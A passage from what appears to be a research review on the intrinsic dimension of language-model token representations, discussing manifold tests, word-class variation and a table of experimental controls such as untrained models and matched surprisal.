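| Tokens at which the test rejects a manifold | 3 | 2 |

The median of 507 differs from the published 389 because Quemy used a different sample of tokens and a different range of radii. The very high dimensions clearly depend on the short rows, so they are poor evidence that the table as a whole is not a manifold. The formal rejections are better evidence, but they concern only a few tokens. Quemy does not explain the rejections.

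Even without its short rows, the table has a dimension of 41 at small radii and 57 at large ones. Passing the test would not prove that a shape is a manifold, since a test can fail to detect a violation when there are few points nearby.

The starting vectors of a whole vocabulary are also a different set of points from the contextual vectors of one prompt. The uniform-density checks by Viswanathan and colleagues did not test whether the dimension is the same around every token. Vallisa and colleagues found different dimensions around different word classes in the early and middle layers, which suggests that it varies, although word frequency could produce the same pattern. If it does vary, prompt-level ID is an average over regions and can change when the share of tokens in each region changes. A text with more nouns could then have a different ID even if the geometry around each word class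 stayed the same.

### Controls and what they rule out

No single control accounts for all of these causes. An untrained model would be especially informative because it has the same architecture, vocabulary and token order as the trained model but has learned nothing about meaning. If shuffling raised the ID of its token clouds as much as in the trained model, the rise would not require learned relations. If shuffling raised the ID only in the trained model, architecture alone could not explain the rise, but learned word patterns still could.

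The table brings together controls from studies of ID and from studies of token relations.

| Control | What it rules out | Experiments that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched word counts | Differences in vocabulary or in how often words occur | Shuffling by Viswanathan and colleagues, but not their random replacement; samples matched by Osman and colleagues |
| Matched surprisal | Differences in average predictability | No prompt-level ID experiment covered here; Viswanathan and colleagues correlated surprisal with ID but did not match it |
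| Excluded neighbours in time | A false dimension caused by closeness in the sequence | Theiler's time series; not described by Viswanathan and colleagues or Vallisa and colleagues |
| Untrained model | Effects of architecture and input alone | Cheng and colleagues for last-token ID; Clark and colleagues for attention; Diego-Simón and colleagues for probes; not described in either prompt-level study above |
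| Several estimators and scales | Results that depend on one formula or neighbourhood size | Viswanathan and colleagues; Osman and colleagues; several estimators only: Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio |
| Labelled relations | Mistaking a general change for a link between particular tokens | Clark and colleagues; Hewitt and Manning; Park and colleagues with invented links; Vallisa and colleagues had only word-class labels |
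| Intervention | A relation that researchers can decode but the model does not use | Kamath and colleagues; Arditi; Park and colleagues; none of them measured prompt-level ID |
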